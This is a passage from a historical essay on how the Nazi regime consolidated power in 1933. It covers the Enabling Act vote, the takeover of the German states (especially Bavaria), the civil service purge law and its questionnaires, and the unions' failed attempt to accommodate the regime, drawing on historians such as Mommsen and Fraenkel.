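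The first explanation for the yes votes is coercion. Rossol and Ziemann, for example, write that the Catholic parties voted yes out of fear and because Hitler's promises had lured them. Ermakoff objects that the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre and still voted no. He also rejects the claim that the Social Democrats had nothing left to lose, because some of them thought abstaining might preserve a chance of coexisting with the regime. Threats can also make people more determined to resist.

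This comparison shows that fear alone was not enough to make a party vote yes, but it does not show that the Centre would have voted the same way without the SA in the building. The two parties also faced different choices. Rossol and Ziemann point out that the Social Democrats knew they could not stop the Act, while the Centre had reason to think its votes counted. A party that expects to lose can vote on principle more easily than one that may be blamed for the result, and Kaas's remark about responsibility fits this difference.

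A second explanation is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy, claimed after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known what Hitler would do. Ermakoff finds this implausible. Hitler had told a court in 1930 that his party would take power legally in order to overthrow the existing system. In February 1933 Eugen Bolz, a Centre deputy who led the government of Württemberg, attacked the Nazi belief that the state could do anything. Kaas warned in the Centre's bulletin of a dictatorship, and a confidential Centre memo described what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Ermakoff adds that people seek out information when the stakes are high, and that a public vote makes self-deception harder. He suspects that the deputies made their decision first and then played down the danger to justify it.

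The Social Democrats' vote against the Act supports his argument, since they had much the same public information. But his evidence is about the Nazis' aims, and a deputy could know that Hitler wanted a dictatorship and still misjudge whether Hindenburg would restrain him, or whether a refusal would bring something worse. Some deputies probably did miscalculate in this way, particularly those who took the Act's written limits seriously.

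The third explanation is that the Centre's deputies were never fully committed to democracy and sympathised with a more hierarchical order. The Social Democrats' vote cannot test this, because a party with different beliefs would probably vote differently anyway. Ermakoff relies instead on the Centre's behaviour. Brüning, Dessauer and the three dissenters agonised, which people who welcome a change do not usually do. This rules out enthusiasm for most of the deputies, although a deputy could also be torn because he was partly sympathetic.

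Ermakoff's own explanation is that most of the deputies were undecided and looked to one another for a lead. It fits Kaas's remark better than the other three, but fear also played a part, because it gave the deputies their reason to avoid standing out.

### What legality did for the government

In 1920 Brecht could refuse Kapp because no lawful authority had told officials to obey him. In March 1933 the decree carried the signatures of the president, the chancellor and two ministers, and the Enabling Act had the necessary majority. An official could carry out an order to detain a Communist or remove a state minister and believe that he was doing his job. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, judges did not challenge the Enabling Act, saw Hitler's government as legitimate, and still considered themselves servants of the state who owed it their support.

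Precedent also helped justify the decree. Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office, later defended Hindenburg's signature by pointing to Ebert's similar decrees, and newspapers compared the decree with the state of emergency of 1923. Waldhoff's lecture slides on constitutional history, *Verfassungsgeschichte*, describe legality as a cloak at home and a means of calming opinion abroad. On the night of the fire, the foreign minister assured the French ambassador that the army would not be involved.

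The unions that called the general strike of 1920 were defending the lawful government, but in 1933 section 4 of the fire decree made it a crime to urge officials to refuse orders issued under it. Defending the constitution therefore meant breaking the law, which would have troubled the officials and trade unionists whose politics rested on respect for the law.

Legality's contribution is hard to measure because fear and agreement with the government also produced obedience. The best evidence that it mattered is the effort the Nazis put into legal procedure. They already controlled the Prussian police and had tens of thousands of SA men in the streets, yet they negotiated for a two-thirds majority and passed a special law to execute one man. They evidently thought legal form would get them cooperation that force alone would not.

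By the usual count, the cabinet enacted almost a thousand laws between 1933 and 1945, while the Reichstag passed seven. *Enabling Act of 1933*, an archived encyclopedia article, notes that the Reichstag renewed the Act twice, which accounts for two of the seven. The other five were the law of January 1934 that abolished the state parliaments, the three Nuremberg laws of 1935, which included the ban on marriage between Jews and non-Jews, and the law annexing Danzig in 1939. The Reichstag had passed only five laws in 1932, so the Act completed a decline that was already far advanced.

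Ordinary law survived in part. In *The Dual State* (1941), Ernst Fraenkel, a Berlin lawyer who left Germany in 1938, described two systems operating side by side. In the "normative state", officials and courts still applied statutes, so people could enforce a contract or collect a debt much as before. In the "prerogative state", the police and the party acted without legal limits or restraint by the courts. The political authorities decided which system applied, and they could bring any matter under the prerogative state by declaring it political.

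Fraenkel called the Reichstag Fire Decree the constitutional charter of the Third Reich because it freed the police from the law. Raithel and Strenge think this label undervalues the Enabling Act, which gave the regime its power to make law. Fraenkel's "dual state" needed both texts. The decree let the police hold people without a judge, and the Act let the government keep issuing valid statutes for judges and officials to apply to everyone else.

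## The takeover of the German states in March 1933

In 1933 Germany's police belonged to its 17 states, so Hitler's government could arrest its opponents across the country only if it controlled the state interior ministries. It already controlled the most important one, in Prussia, which had about two thirds of Germany's territory and three fifths of its people. The national government had run Prussia through a Reich commissioner since July 1932.

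### Prussia

*The “Machtergreifung”*, in the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, points out that Hitler did not need a separate seizure of power in Prussia, because Papen remained Reich commissioner and Göring became interior minister under him on 30 January. Papen had already replaced dozens of Social Democratic and liberal police chiefs and regional administrators with conservatives after July 1932. In February 1933 Göring removed more police chiefs and enrolled the 50,000 auxiliaries from the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm. Their opponents had no other police to turn to, and auxiliaries could now arrest people they had fought in the street a few weeks earlier.

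On 6 February a presidential decree dismissed what was left of the elected Prussian government. In October the State Court had let the deposed ministers go on representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the upper house, and the decree took away this last power. According to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, the Reich government was trying to paralyse the Reichsrat at the time.

### The sequence in the other states

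Berlin had to put little or no pressure on seven of the other 16 states. The Nazis already led four of them and began leading a fifth, Lippe, on 7 February. In Brunswick and Mecklenburg-Strelitz they were part of coalition governments, which they took over completely in May. The Nazis took control of the remaining nine states between 5 and 18 March.

The takeovers followed much the same course. The Nazis demanded that the state government put one of their own in charge of the police. SA and SS men held threatening demonstrations in the larger cities and raised the swastika flag on the town halls. Frick, the national interior minister, could then invoke the Reichstag Fire Decree and send a Reich commissioner to restore order. The decree was officially a defence against Communist violence, but the Nazis had caused the disorder in these cities.

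The takeovers began in Hamburg. On the evening of the 5 March election, SA and SS men occupied the city hall, while Frick's ministry decided that the senate, the city-state's government, had to follow Nazi guidelines. The mayor resigned in protest. The new senate included six Nazis, two members of the DNVP and two of the Stahlhelm. German History in Documents and Images' *The So-Called Coordination* describes Hamburg as the precedent for similar actions across the country, which combined force by local Nazis with orders from the national government.

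| State | Date in March 1933 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 5–8 March | SA and SS occupied the city hall; a Nazi-led senate under Carl Vincent Krogmann took office on 8 March |
| Schaumburg-Lippe | 8 March | Kurt Matthaei became Reich commissioner; an all-Nazi government followed on 1 April |
| Bavaria | 9–16 March | Franz von Epp became Reich commissioner and took over the government a week later |
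| Saxony | 10 March | Reich commissioner Manfred von Killinger formed a Nazi-led coalition |
| Baden | 10 March | Reich commissioner Robert Wagner formed an all-Nazi government |
| Lübeck | 11 March | Friedrich Völtzer became Reich commissioner |
| Hesse | 13 March | Ferdinand Werner formed an all-Nazi government |
| Württemberg | 15 March | Wilhelm Murr formed a Nazi-led coalition |
| Bremen | 18 March | Richard Markert formed an all-Nazi senate |

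The Nazis also took over towns and cities, forcing out about 70 mayors and 500 senior municipal officials by the end of May.

### Bavaria

Hitler expected the strongest resistance in Bavaria, from Catholics and monarchists. Heinrich Held of the Bavarian People's Party (BVP), the Centre Party's Bavarian counterpart, had been Bavaria's premier since 1924. His government had lost its majority in 1930 and stayed on only because nobody could form another. The BVP won 45 seats in the state election of April 1932, the Nazis 43 and the Social Democrats 20, but the BVP and the Social Democrats were too hostile to each other to govern together. Held relied instead on the DNVP, as Ziegler notes in *Cabinet Held IV, 1932-1933*. From January 1933 the DNVP was also Hitler's coalition partner.

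Held's main protection was a promise from Hindenburg, who wrote to him on 4 February that he did not intend to send a Reich commissioner to Bavaria. Later that month Hindenburg said much the same to Fritz Schäffer, the BVP's chairman. Papen told Schäffer on 5 February that states with a socialist police minister had to expect a commissioner, and a week later a forerunner of such a commissioner arrived in Hesse. The BVP's news service warned that a commissioner who crossed the river Main would be declaring war on all the southern states, and Schäffer said in public that Bavaria might arrest him. Karl Schwend describes these weeks in a chapter of Matthias and Morsey's *Das Ende der Parteien 1933* (1960).

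Schwend, though sympathetic to the party, concedes that this language went well beyond the party's real strength and rested on an illusion about Hindenburg. On 24 February Frick announced in Hamburg that the government would bring defiant states into line, and he mentioned Bavaria. The same day Hitler told an audience in Munich that he was a Bavarian by birth and descent who loved the city without limit, according to Ziegler's *Hitler und Bayern* (2004). Papen, who was standing for parliament in Munich, wrote to Held that the president's assurances still applied.

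Four days later the fire decree made those assurances worthless. Hindenburg had promised not to send a commissioner himself, but the decree let the cabinet take over a state's powers without asking him.

Bavarian monarchists had another plan, which Schäffer supported. The state government would appoint Crown Prince Rupprecht, heir to the former royal house, as general state commissioner with wide powers, and he would then restore the monarchy. They reasoned that Berlin would find a king harder to push aside than a premier without a majority. Rupprecht was willing, and some Social Democrats approved, according to a 1948 letter by one of them, Wilhelm Hoegner. But Hindenburg showed no wish to help, even through the army, and Held set conditions so demanding that they amounted to a refusal. On 1 March Hitler warned Held that a restoration would end in catastrophe. Held revived the Bayernwacht,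 a self-defence organisation, and acted firmly against the Communists so that Berlin would have no excuse to intervene.

In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 43.1 per cent of the Bavarian vote and the BVP 27.2 per cent. The result had no legal effect on the state government, but Held's cabinet agreed to seek a coalition with the Nazis, which Hitler also supported. Meanwhile Hitler was in Berlin planning the next steps in Bavaria with Röhm, the SA leader, and Adolf Wagner, the Nazi leader in Munich.

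At midday on 9 March Röhm, Wagner and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, went to Held's office while the SA staged a mass demonstration in the city. They demanded that he appoint Epp, a retired general and Nazi deputy, as general state commissioner to deal with what they called an unsettled situation. Held called together his cabinet, which refused and offered a coalition instead.

Held's government then appealed repeatedly to Berlin for support and tried to persuade the army in Munich to intervene, but both attempts failed. The army had little reason to act, since its commanders answered to Blomberg, the defence minister, who had urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. When the Nazi delegation returned in the afternoon, this time with Epp, Held's side refused again and the talks ended.

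By then the refusal hardly mattered, because Frick had already ordered Epp's appointment as Reich commissioner under the fire decree, supposedly without telling Hitler or Hindenburg. News of this reached the Nazi headquarters in Munich that afternoon, but the official telegram did not reach Held's government until 8.45 p.m., and Held protested. That day the SA also wrecked the offices of the *Münchener Post*, a Social Democratic newspaper, and Nazis attacked former ministers, trade unionists and Jews.

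Historisches Lexikon Bayerns leaves open why the delegation demanded a general state commissioner when Berlin was already planning to send a Reich commissioner. A general state commissioner would have been Held's own appointee. The Nazis in Munich may have wanted the Bavarian government to surrender its powers itself, with Frick's order in reserve, or they may simply have had a different plan from Berlin's.

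Formally, Epp's powers covered only public order, and his appointment did not remove the government. He told the public that Bavaria was not losing its power, but he immediately put commissioners into the ministries, and they did the governing. The ministers tried to stay in office, but the commissioners pushed them aside. The day after Epp's appointment, the Evening Post wrongly reported in *Hitler and Henchmen* (1933) that the cabinet had resigned for fear of a demonstration.

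Held left for Switzerland on 15 March, citing his health, and sent letters in which he seemed to give up his duties temporarily. The next day Epp made himself acting premier without any legal procedure. He gave Wagner the interior ministry, and Himmler took charge of the political police. SA special commissioners went into every government and district office.

On 19 March Held wrote to Epp from near Lugano. Bischel and Menges (2020), in *Dokumente zur „Geschichte des modernen Bayern“*, include the letter and explain that Held regarded himself as premier until a new government took office constitutionally. He addressed Epp only as police commissioner and described himself as on leave. In most of the letter, though, he defended his reputation. The Nazi press had claimed that a telephone call from Vienna had encouraged him to resist, and Held gave his word of honour that his policy had always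 been German and anti-Marxist. He had evidently accepted that he could not get his office back.

### The laws that ended state autonomy

By 18 March every state had a Nazi-led government, a coalition that included Nazis, or a Reich commissioner. The state governments filled the Reichsrat, so after these takeovers it was unlikely to object to the Enabling Act of 23 March.

The cabinet used its new powers to make the takeovers permanent. The law of 31 March, which had *Gleichschaltung* in its title, redistributed the seats in the state parliaments according to the Reichstag vote of 5 March. It left out Prussia, which had also elected a new parliament on 5 March. In Bavaria the Nazis and the DNVP now had 56 seats against 47 for the BVP and the Social Democrats. The law also let the state governments legislate without their parliaments, as the national cabinet could. In late April the Bavarian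 parliament passed an enabling act, with only the Social Democrats opposed, and never met again.

Under another clause, dissolving the Reichstag would also dissolve every state parliament. This happened on 14 October 1933. The government held a new Reichstag election in November but none for the states.

The law of 7 April put a Reich governor in each state to supervise it. The president appointed the governors on Hitler's advice. The governors could appoint and dismiss the premier, senior officials and judges, dissolve the state parliament and issue state laws. The law also banned state parliaments from passing votes of no confidence, so state ministers depended on a governor chosen by Hitler. Most governors were regional leaders of the Nazi Party. Epp, a Catholic general with a following among Bavarian conservatives, was an exception.

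The law of 30 January 1934, just six articles long, abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereignty to the Reich and placed their governments under the national government. The states survived as administrative districts. When the bill was introduced, the Reichstag consisted almost entirely of Nazis, and Göring took it through three readings in under five minutes.

Two weeks later, on 14 February, the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat. This plainly broke Article 2 of the Enabling Act, which barred cabinet laws from affecting the Reichsrat as an institution. The government had a possible defence, because Article 4 of the January law let it make new constitutional law and set no such limit. But the government had excluded every rival party from the Reichstag that passed that law. Article 2 had also offered little protection from the start, because it covered the Reichsrat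 but not the state governments that appointed its members, and the Nazis had already taken those over.

### Why the states did not protect one another

The loss of Prussia did the most to make joint resistance impractical. The other 16 states together had about two fifths of Germany's population, and several already had Nazi governments. Göring controlled the Prussian police. Only the army could have stopped him and the SA together, and the army answered to the president. But Prussia's fall was also a warning, which gave the other states almost eight months to prepare. Ehberger (2010), in *Eindrucksvolle Quelle zur Weimarer Zeit*, writes that it seemed to threaten every state with a commissioner and that Held's government fought desperately for Bavaria's rights from then on.

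The fire decree was also an obstacle, because it let the Reich cabinet alone decide whether a state was keeping order. Held's crackdown on the Communists therefore could not protect him, and a neighbouring state that came to his aid would have been defying a decree signed by the president. The courts were too slow to help. The State Court had taken three months to rule on Prussia, whereas nine states fell in two weeks in March 1933. Epp arrived with limited powers while Held's cabinet was still nominally in office, so neighbouring governments could not easily call any single act a coup.

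The election probably hurt the state governments' morale more than their legal position. Most of them, including Held's in Bavaria, had no majority in their own parliaments, and the Nazis had now come first even in Catholic areas. That made a coalition with the Nazis look sensible, and a cabinet negotiating with a party is poorly placed to organise resistance to it. But most Bavarians had voted for other parties, so Held could still have claimed to speak for them.

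I have found no sign of a joint plan among the southern states beyond the BVP's warning about the Main.

Each state government dealt with Berlin on its own. Hindenburg gave assurances to Bavaria, and Papen's remark about socialist police ministers gave conservative governments a reason to think that Berlin would spare them. The BVP's hostility to the Social Democrats made cooperation with states like Hesse even harder. A common plan might have helped in the autumn of 1932, but by March, with the decree in force and the army unwilling to act, it could probably have done little more than delay the takeovers.

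The Bavarian case suggests that the state governments fell to a common cause more than to a cascade in which each surrender encouraged the next. Held's cabinet refused the Nazi demand on 9 March even though Hamburg had already fallen, and it lost because Frick overruled it. This is only one state, though, and Historisches Lexikon Bayerns notes that historians have not yet compared the takeovers thoroughly. They still dispute whether Bavaria collapsed from internal weakness or under pressure from Berlin.

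Held's one remaining option on 9 March was to let the police fire on the SA. The Bavarian police had done so in 1923, when Hitler tried to seize power in Munich, and the putsch collapsed. Held did not permit it this time. Hitler was now chancellor, and his interior minister was backing the SA. Held also could not be sure of his own police. Ehberger notes that repeated pay cuts had severely tested their loyalty.

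## The civil service purge and the records it used

The Nazis who took over the state ministries in March 1933 had to govern through officials appointed by earlier governments. One new minister found only 18 party members in a department of more than 2,000 people, according to Morstein Marx's *German Bureaucracy in Transition* (1934). Prussia had forbidden its officials in 1930 to take part in the Nazi or Communist Party.

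Germany had about 1.5 million civil servants (*Beamte*), whose tenure and pensions the law protected, and at least as many other public employees and workers, according to Mommsen's study of the civil service under Hitler, *Beamtentum im Dritten Reich* (1966). In February and March local Nazis drove large numbers of municipal officials out of their posts, sometimes just to take their jobs. No law allowed the authorities to dismiss these officials, and many applied for pensions that public budgets could hardly bear. The interior ministry also feared that if the party continued, there would soon be no working administration left.

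The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, issued on 7 April, gave the government a legal way to remove opponents and Jews. It was also supposed to stop the party from removing people as it pleased.

Papen had tried to shape the law. Johannes Popitz, the acting Prussian finance minister, drafted a bill that let the authorities retire any official without giving a reason. Papen invited the ministers concerned to discuss it on 27 March, but Frick's interior ministry took over the drafting and the meeting never took place. Hanns Seel, an official in the ministry, wrote the version that singled out Communists and Jews. Mommsen reconstructed these events from incomplete files and regards the effort as Papen's last attempt at legislation.

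### What the law allowed

Section 1 of the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* let the authorities remove civil servants "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (translation from German History in Documents and Images). The law covered national, state and municipal officials and those of public corporations, but not the churches. An ordinance of 6 May confirmed that it included judges, schoolteachers and professors, even professors who had already stopped teaching. The states could add their own rules, but not more lenient ones (*Third Ordinance to Implement the Law for the Re-Establishment*, translated by Tschentscher).

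Section 2 dismissed people who had become officials since the revolution of 9 November 1918 without the usual training or "other qualifications". They lost their titles and pension rights and received three months' pay. The target was the "party-book official", whom the right accused of owing his job to a party membership card. Mommsen thinks the drafters added "other qualifications" to protect untrained Nazis. On 11 April an ordinance declared every Communist unqualified. The labour ministry objected that this would also apply to Communists who had been officials since before 1918, so the government added section 2a, which dismissed all Communists. Few party-book officials were found. Morstein Marx cites a Hamburg press release of August 1933 that listed 69 recent removals, only two of them on this ground.

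Section 3 required the retirement of officials "of non-Aryan descent", and under the interior ministry's rules one Jewish grandparent was enough. Hindenburg insisted on exemptions for those who had been officials since before August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The ministry accepted this without much resistance, probably because it wrongly believed that most Jews had avoided military service. The exemptions lasted until 1935, the year after Hindenburg died.

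Retirement often meant dismissal without a pension, because section 8 required ten years of service to receive one. Section 9, which the Virginia Holocaust Museum reproduces, counted only public service that had prepared the official for his last post. When the labour ministry asked to keep several blind Jewish employees at an institution for the blind, the interior ministry refused.

Mommsen regards section 4 as the political core of the law. It let the authorities dismiss anyone whose past political activity gave no guarantee that he would support the national state "at all times and without reservation". The wording was vague enough to cover almost any opponent. Those dismissed received three months' pay and then three quarters of their pension, if they had earned one. On 22 March, the day before voting for the Enabling Act, the Centre Party had obtained a promise that its officials would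 keep their jobs, but did not insist on having this written into the Act. On 25 April Frick told his fellow ministers that membership of the Centre was no protection.

Section 5 allowed the authorities to transfer an official to a lower post on the same pay. Section 6 allowed them to simplify the administration by retiring officials who were still fit for work, provided they did not refill the posts. Some offices refilled them anyway. Others used section 6 to spare a colleague the disgrace and reduced pension that came with section 4.

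Under section 7, the highest national or state authority made each decision, and nobody could appeal. Officials were supposed to get three days to respond to the case against them, where feasible. The authorities had until 30 September 1933 to finish.

A law of 30 June applied to people whom the April law had spared. It barred anyone married to a "non-Aryan" from appointment and required the dismissal of officials who entered such a marriage. It also raised to 35 the minimum age at which a woman could become an official for life, and set aside the constitution's guarantee of equal pay for women officials.

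### From questionnaire to dismissal

On 20 April Seel said that the ministry did not intend to reopen hundreds of thousands of cases. The ordinance of 6 May accordingly prescribed a standard questionnaire only for people who probably fell under sections 2 to 4. But local personnel officers could usually identify these people only by asking everybody, so the great majority of officials, employees and workers had to fill in the form.

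Civil servants had to fill in a questionnaire about their education, career, military service, politics, ancestry and memberships. Museum Wolmirstedt's *Anleitung zur Ausfüllung Fragebogen Wiederherstellung des Berufsbeamtentums, 1933* describes the four sheets of instructions that one man in this small Prussian town received on 26 June. They explained how full each answer should be and which documents he had to attach. Anhalt's state government also asked about Rotary Club membership, according to the Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt record *Durchführung des Gesetztes zur Wiederherstellung des Berufsbeamtentums in Bereich des anhaltischen Staatsministeriums*.

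The interior ministry saw no need to demand proof of ancestry in every case, but its adviser on race, Achim Gercke, insisted on it. From July he alone decided doubtful cases.

Officials checked the answers against other records. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Prussian finance minister ordered the immediate dismissal of all employees who had denied Jewish descent or lied about their party. An official with something to hide could therefore lose his job whether he lied or told the truth. The state did not need an existing file on him, because he had to supply the evidence himself.

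Each case then went up through every level of the administration, often with queries to the interior and finance ministries. The personnel offices could not keep up. Many had new and inexperienced staff, partly because Frick wanted convinced Nazis in these posts, and the party kept demanding jobs for its own members. The government extended the deadline several times, and the law lapsed in 1937.

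Delay protected some people. Mommsen finds it hard to tell passive resistance from ordinary slackness, but an office that delayed a case could hope the deadline would pass. The most stubborn case he mentions began in 1933, when the authorities ordered the dismissal of Kurt Büttner, a clerk with one Jewish parent at the pensions office in Chemnitz. His office, backed by the labour ministry, kept objecting until August 1939, when Hitler's deputy allowed him to stay.

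### How many left and how many stayed

The published record contains no complete national count of the purge. The best figures come from separate returns for Hamburg and the Prussian courts, and from Schütze, the head of personnel at the interior ministry, who compared Prussia's general administration with that of the other states. The table gives the number of people affected and their share of all posts.

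| Group | Posts | Affected on racial or political grounds (sections 2–4) | Transferred or retired (sections 5–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, Prussia | 1,663 | 211 (12.7%) | 258 (15.5%) |
| Senior officials, other states | 2,339 | 106 (4.5%) | 143 (6.1%) |
| Judges, prosecutors and justice ministry officials, Prussia | 6,560 | 228 (3.5%) | 192 (2.9%) |
| Officials of all ranks, Hamburg | 2,666 | 69 (2.6%) | 287 (10.8%) |

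The figures for the Prussian courts come from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, and the others from Mommsen. The right-hand column mixes political removals with ordinary reorganisation and includes people who only changed posts. None of the figures include everyone the Nazis had forced out before 7 April.

The law affected more than a quarter of senior posts in Prussia and about a tenth in the other states. Schütze attributed the difference to the interior ministry's firmer control over Prussia. Mommsen adds that Social Democrats had risen to senior posts in large numbers only in Prussia, and that most Jewish officials worked there.

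In the middle and lower ranks, the authorities used sections 2 to 4 against only 1.13 per cent of officials in Prussia and 1.79 per cent in the other states. Well over 90 per cent of officials in these ranks kept their posts. Mommsen attributes the harsher treatment of junior staff outside Prussia to Nazi governors finding jobs for their followers.

The national tax administration was especially restrained. By December 1933 it had opened 253 cases for political unreliability and dismissed or retired 49 people. It dropped 172 of the cases because it did not regard membership of the Social Democrats or the Centre as sufficient grounds. At the other extreme, the employment service, where many trade unionists worked, dismissed 3,160 employees and workers, two thirds of them for their politics.

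The universities also lost far more people than the administration did. According to Mommsen, the education authorities generally removed teachers only for open opposition, but the universities were the exception. Most estimates of the loss fall between a seventh and a fifth of university teachers. A professor who lost his post under the law also lost his licence to teach, so he could not continue as a private lecturer.

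Mommsen concludes that the purge hardly changed the civil service as a whole. The Nazis gained the most ground in the towns and the least in the national ministries. He doubts that the law was worth the trouble to the government, since transfers and early retirement could have achieved much of what it did, apart from removing Jews.

This judgement fits the numbers, but the law may have had effects that the numbers don't measure. Every official who filled in the form knew that his superiors could use section 4 against him, and many hurried to join the party that spring. Mommsen thinks it probably goes too far to say that Frick intended to terrorise the service. The ministry was worried about unrest among officials, and in October it told the other ministries to let staff who asked know whether there was a case against them.

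### Why the officials stayed

Most accounts say the officials cooperated because they were conservative, many disliked the republic, and they hoped a national government would free the administration from party politics. Mommsen agrees with much of this, and writes that most officials thought Jews and Communists had no right to their posts and so accepted a short suspension of their own legal protection.

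O'Byrne (2022), in *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins*, objects that largely the same officials had done much the same in 1918, for a government they did not like. That October Theodor Lewald, a senior official in the imperial interior office, drafted the reforms that made the chancellor answerable to parliament. After the Kaiser fell, Lewald helped write the Weimar constitution. The new leader, Friedrich Ebert, publicly asked officials to remain at their posts, and on 14 November the officials, most of them monarchists, declared that they would.

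O'Byrne's main example from 1933 is Franz Schlegelberger, the state secretary in the justice ministry. In early March he told Hitler that executing van der Lubbe under a retroactive law would be beneath a civilised nation. On 21 March he brought the cabinet the decree on special courts, and on 24 March he brought it a draft law permitting the execution. Johannes Krohn of the labour ministry drafted rules for purging the works councils, the elected staff committees in factories. SA gangs were already throwing out the councils' members, and his ministry wanted to control the process. After the war, Krohn said that Hitler's appointment had resembled the many other changes of government he had lived through.

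O'Byrne uses organisational sociology to explain both cases. A ministry motivates its staff through salary, status and prestige, whatever they believe, and it survives by making itself useful to whoever governs. In 1933 party offices were trying to take over the ministries' work, which gave officials another reason to show they could do the work better.

The comparison shows that officials could serve a new regime without agreeing with it, but it is less convincing as evidence that their opinions made no difference in 1933. Lewald worked under the pressure of military defeat, while Schlegelberger soon brought forward repressive measures that went well beyond the van der Lubbe case. O'Byrne also has few diaries or letters to go on, and his examples are senior men in Berlin. The financial risk of leaving may be enough to explain why a clerk stayed in 1933, when millions were unemployed and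 his pension was at stake.

The Kapp Putsch is a problem for the theory that ministries simply adapted to whoever was in power, because officials refused to work for Kapp even though he held the government quarter. O'Byrne cites their refusal as proof that they would serve a republic they disliked. Brecht's explanation that officials followed the lawful head of state fits both 1920 and 1933. It also fits 1918, because the Kaiser released them from their oath.

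### What the records could do

Some of the arrests after the Reichstag fire relied on lists of Communists that the police had compiled before Hitler took office. The republic had reason to keep such lists, since it regarded the Communist Party as a revolutionary organisation. The fire decree removed the legal safeguards, but the names and addresses were still correct, and without them the police could hardly have found so many people at home within hours.

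The questionnaires served the same purpose for the civil service, but more slowly and for people the police had never watched. Turkey applied the same idea when it scored its military officers after the 2016 coup attempt.

The role of the census of 16 June 1933 is much more doubtful. The statistical offices processed the returns on punched cards, using machines from Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary. The position of a hole stood for a trait such as sex or religion, and the machines could sort and count the cards by trait. According to a Los Angeles Times review (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that this technology let the Nazis quickly identify and locate the Jews they later deported. *Big Bad Blue*, a trade-press article on the book in Chief Marketer, dates the first use of punched cards to identify Jews to this census.

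The mid-June census came too late to explain the first purge. By then the police had arrested thousands of Communists, the civil service law was ten weeks old, and personnel offices were already sending out questionnaires. The census also recorded religion, whereas the law depended on grandparents. A Protestant official with a Jewish grandmother would have appeared in the census as a Protestant. The government could use a count by religion to learn how many Jews lived in a district, but a personnel office needed a name and a birth certificate.

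Critics also dispute Black's larger claim, which concerns the wartime deportations. The Times Higher Education reviewer accused him of "backshadowing", or judging people in the 1930s as if they should have known what was coming. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that in 1984 the historians Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth had already documented the use of the machines. Frederick Allen wrote in American Heritage that the machines were so scarce that the SS Race and Settlement Office had none until 1943. Black's reply, American Heritage's *Holocaust Revisionism?*, accused Allen of exaggeration and invention.

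Black accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. Historians still dispute how much the machines sped it up, and critics note that the authorities could also get names from local registers. This dispute has little bearing on the spring of 1933, when the records that mattered were police lists and paper forms.

The government could use the forms to identify officials it wanted to remove, but it had trouble replacing them. The labour ministry resisted parts of the purge because applying the law strictly would have endangered the work of its local offices, and the railways and the post had the same worry. Loyal Nazis were often poor substitutes. The finance ministry retired some party members under section 6 because they were not good enough, despite protests from local party offices. Plans to build a Nazi civil service from scratch never got beyond discussion.

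In 1935 the navy, which needed staff for rearmament, proposed taking back people dismissed under the law. Most ministries were in favour, but the office of Hitler's deputy blocked it in April 1936. Mommsen believes that many of those still fit to work were back in public service when the war began, because there was nobody else to do the jobs.

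## The end of the trade unions and the parties

The unions had done more than anyone to defeat the Kapp putsch in 1920. The Bundestag's *Die Zerschlagung der freien Gewerkschaften am 2. Mai 1933* (2008) describes the Social Democratic unions as the only force left in the spring of 1933 that could have mobilised mass resistance. Their leaders instead tried to come to terms with the government, but the Nazis destroyed the unions anyway.

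### The unions and the Depression

Germany's unions belonged to three political camps. The "free" unions, which were close to the Social Democrats, organised manual workers in the General German Trade Union Federation (ADGB) and office staff in a sister federation. The Christian-national camp included the German National Union of Commercial Employees (DHV), which had long had many Nazi members. The liberal camp's main white-collar union, the Gewerkschaftsbund der Angestellten (GDA), had 301,244 members at the end of 1932 (Watermann 2016, *Die nationalsozialistische ›Gleichschaltung‹ des Gewerkschaftsbundes der Angestellten (GDA) im Jahr 1933*).

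The free unions were by far the largest union group. The Nazi factory organisation, the NSBO, later boasted that the takeover had brought it more than four million workers who had been "Marxist" or "liberal". The figure is propaganda, but it is probably roughly right.

About six million Germans were registered as unemployed in January 1933, including more than two fifths of the ADGB's members. Unemployment made a strike less of a threat and cost the unions money in support payments.

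Strikes still worked in some disputes. White-collar strikes rose sharply in 1932 for the first time in ten years, and Watermann cites research that links the rise to the government's suspension of compulsory arbitration. But those strikes were about pay. Workers who struck against the government would have risked their jobs, and possibly their lives, for a political aim.

### The free unions' attempt at accommodation

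On 28 January the union federations urged Hindenburg not to appoint a "socially reactionary" government. Two days later they jointly warned their members that Hitler stood for the destruction of democracy, but they did not call a strike. Theodor Leipart, the ADGB's chairman, said the immediate task was organisation, not demonstration.

Three chancellors had fallen in the eight months before Hitler took office, and waiting made sense if his government would also be short-lived. In *When the Nazis raided the union headquarters* (2023), the metalworkers' union IG Metall calls the hope that the Nazi "nightmare" would soon pass a fatal mistake.

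After the election of 5 March, SA and SS men attacked free union offices across the country. They wrecked furniture, burned files and beat officials, killing some of them, and the police often refused to intervene. By 4 April, *Der Arbeiter im Betrieb* (1933), the factory-cell supplement of the Nazi newspaper *Der Führer*, was reporting that the SA, the SS and the police were occupying union buildings in all the larger cities.

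The authorities made political neutrality a condition for reopening the unions. In Bavaria, Adolf Wagner, the new Nazi interior commissioner, let them resume business on 15 March if they gave up party politics and cut ties with banned organisations. He told the press that the attacks had happened only because some union buildings had become headquarters for the left. A union leader could conclude that keeping away from the Social Democrats would end the violence.

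Leipart declared the ADGB politically neutral, and the federation then distanced itself from the Social Democrats and sought to cooperate with the Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images. He wanted to stop the ADGB from disintegrating, but the Nazi leadership was already planning to take it over.

| April 1933 | Union leaders | Nazi leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | On 5 April the ADGB declared itself ready to help unify the unions | Hitler put Robert Ley, a senior party organiser, in charge of a secret committee to take over the unions |
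| 9 April | The ADGB proposed a Reich commissioner for the unions and offered its cooperation | The committee was working out the details |
| 13 April | NSBO officials demanded Leipart's resignation; he refused, saying that members had elected him | The committee had its plan ready |
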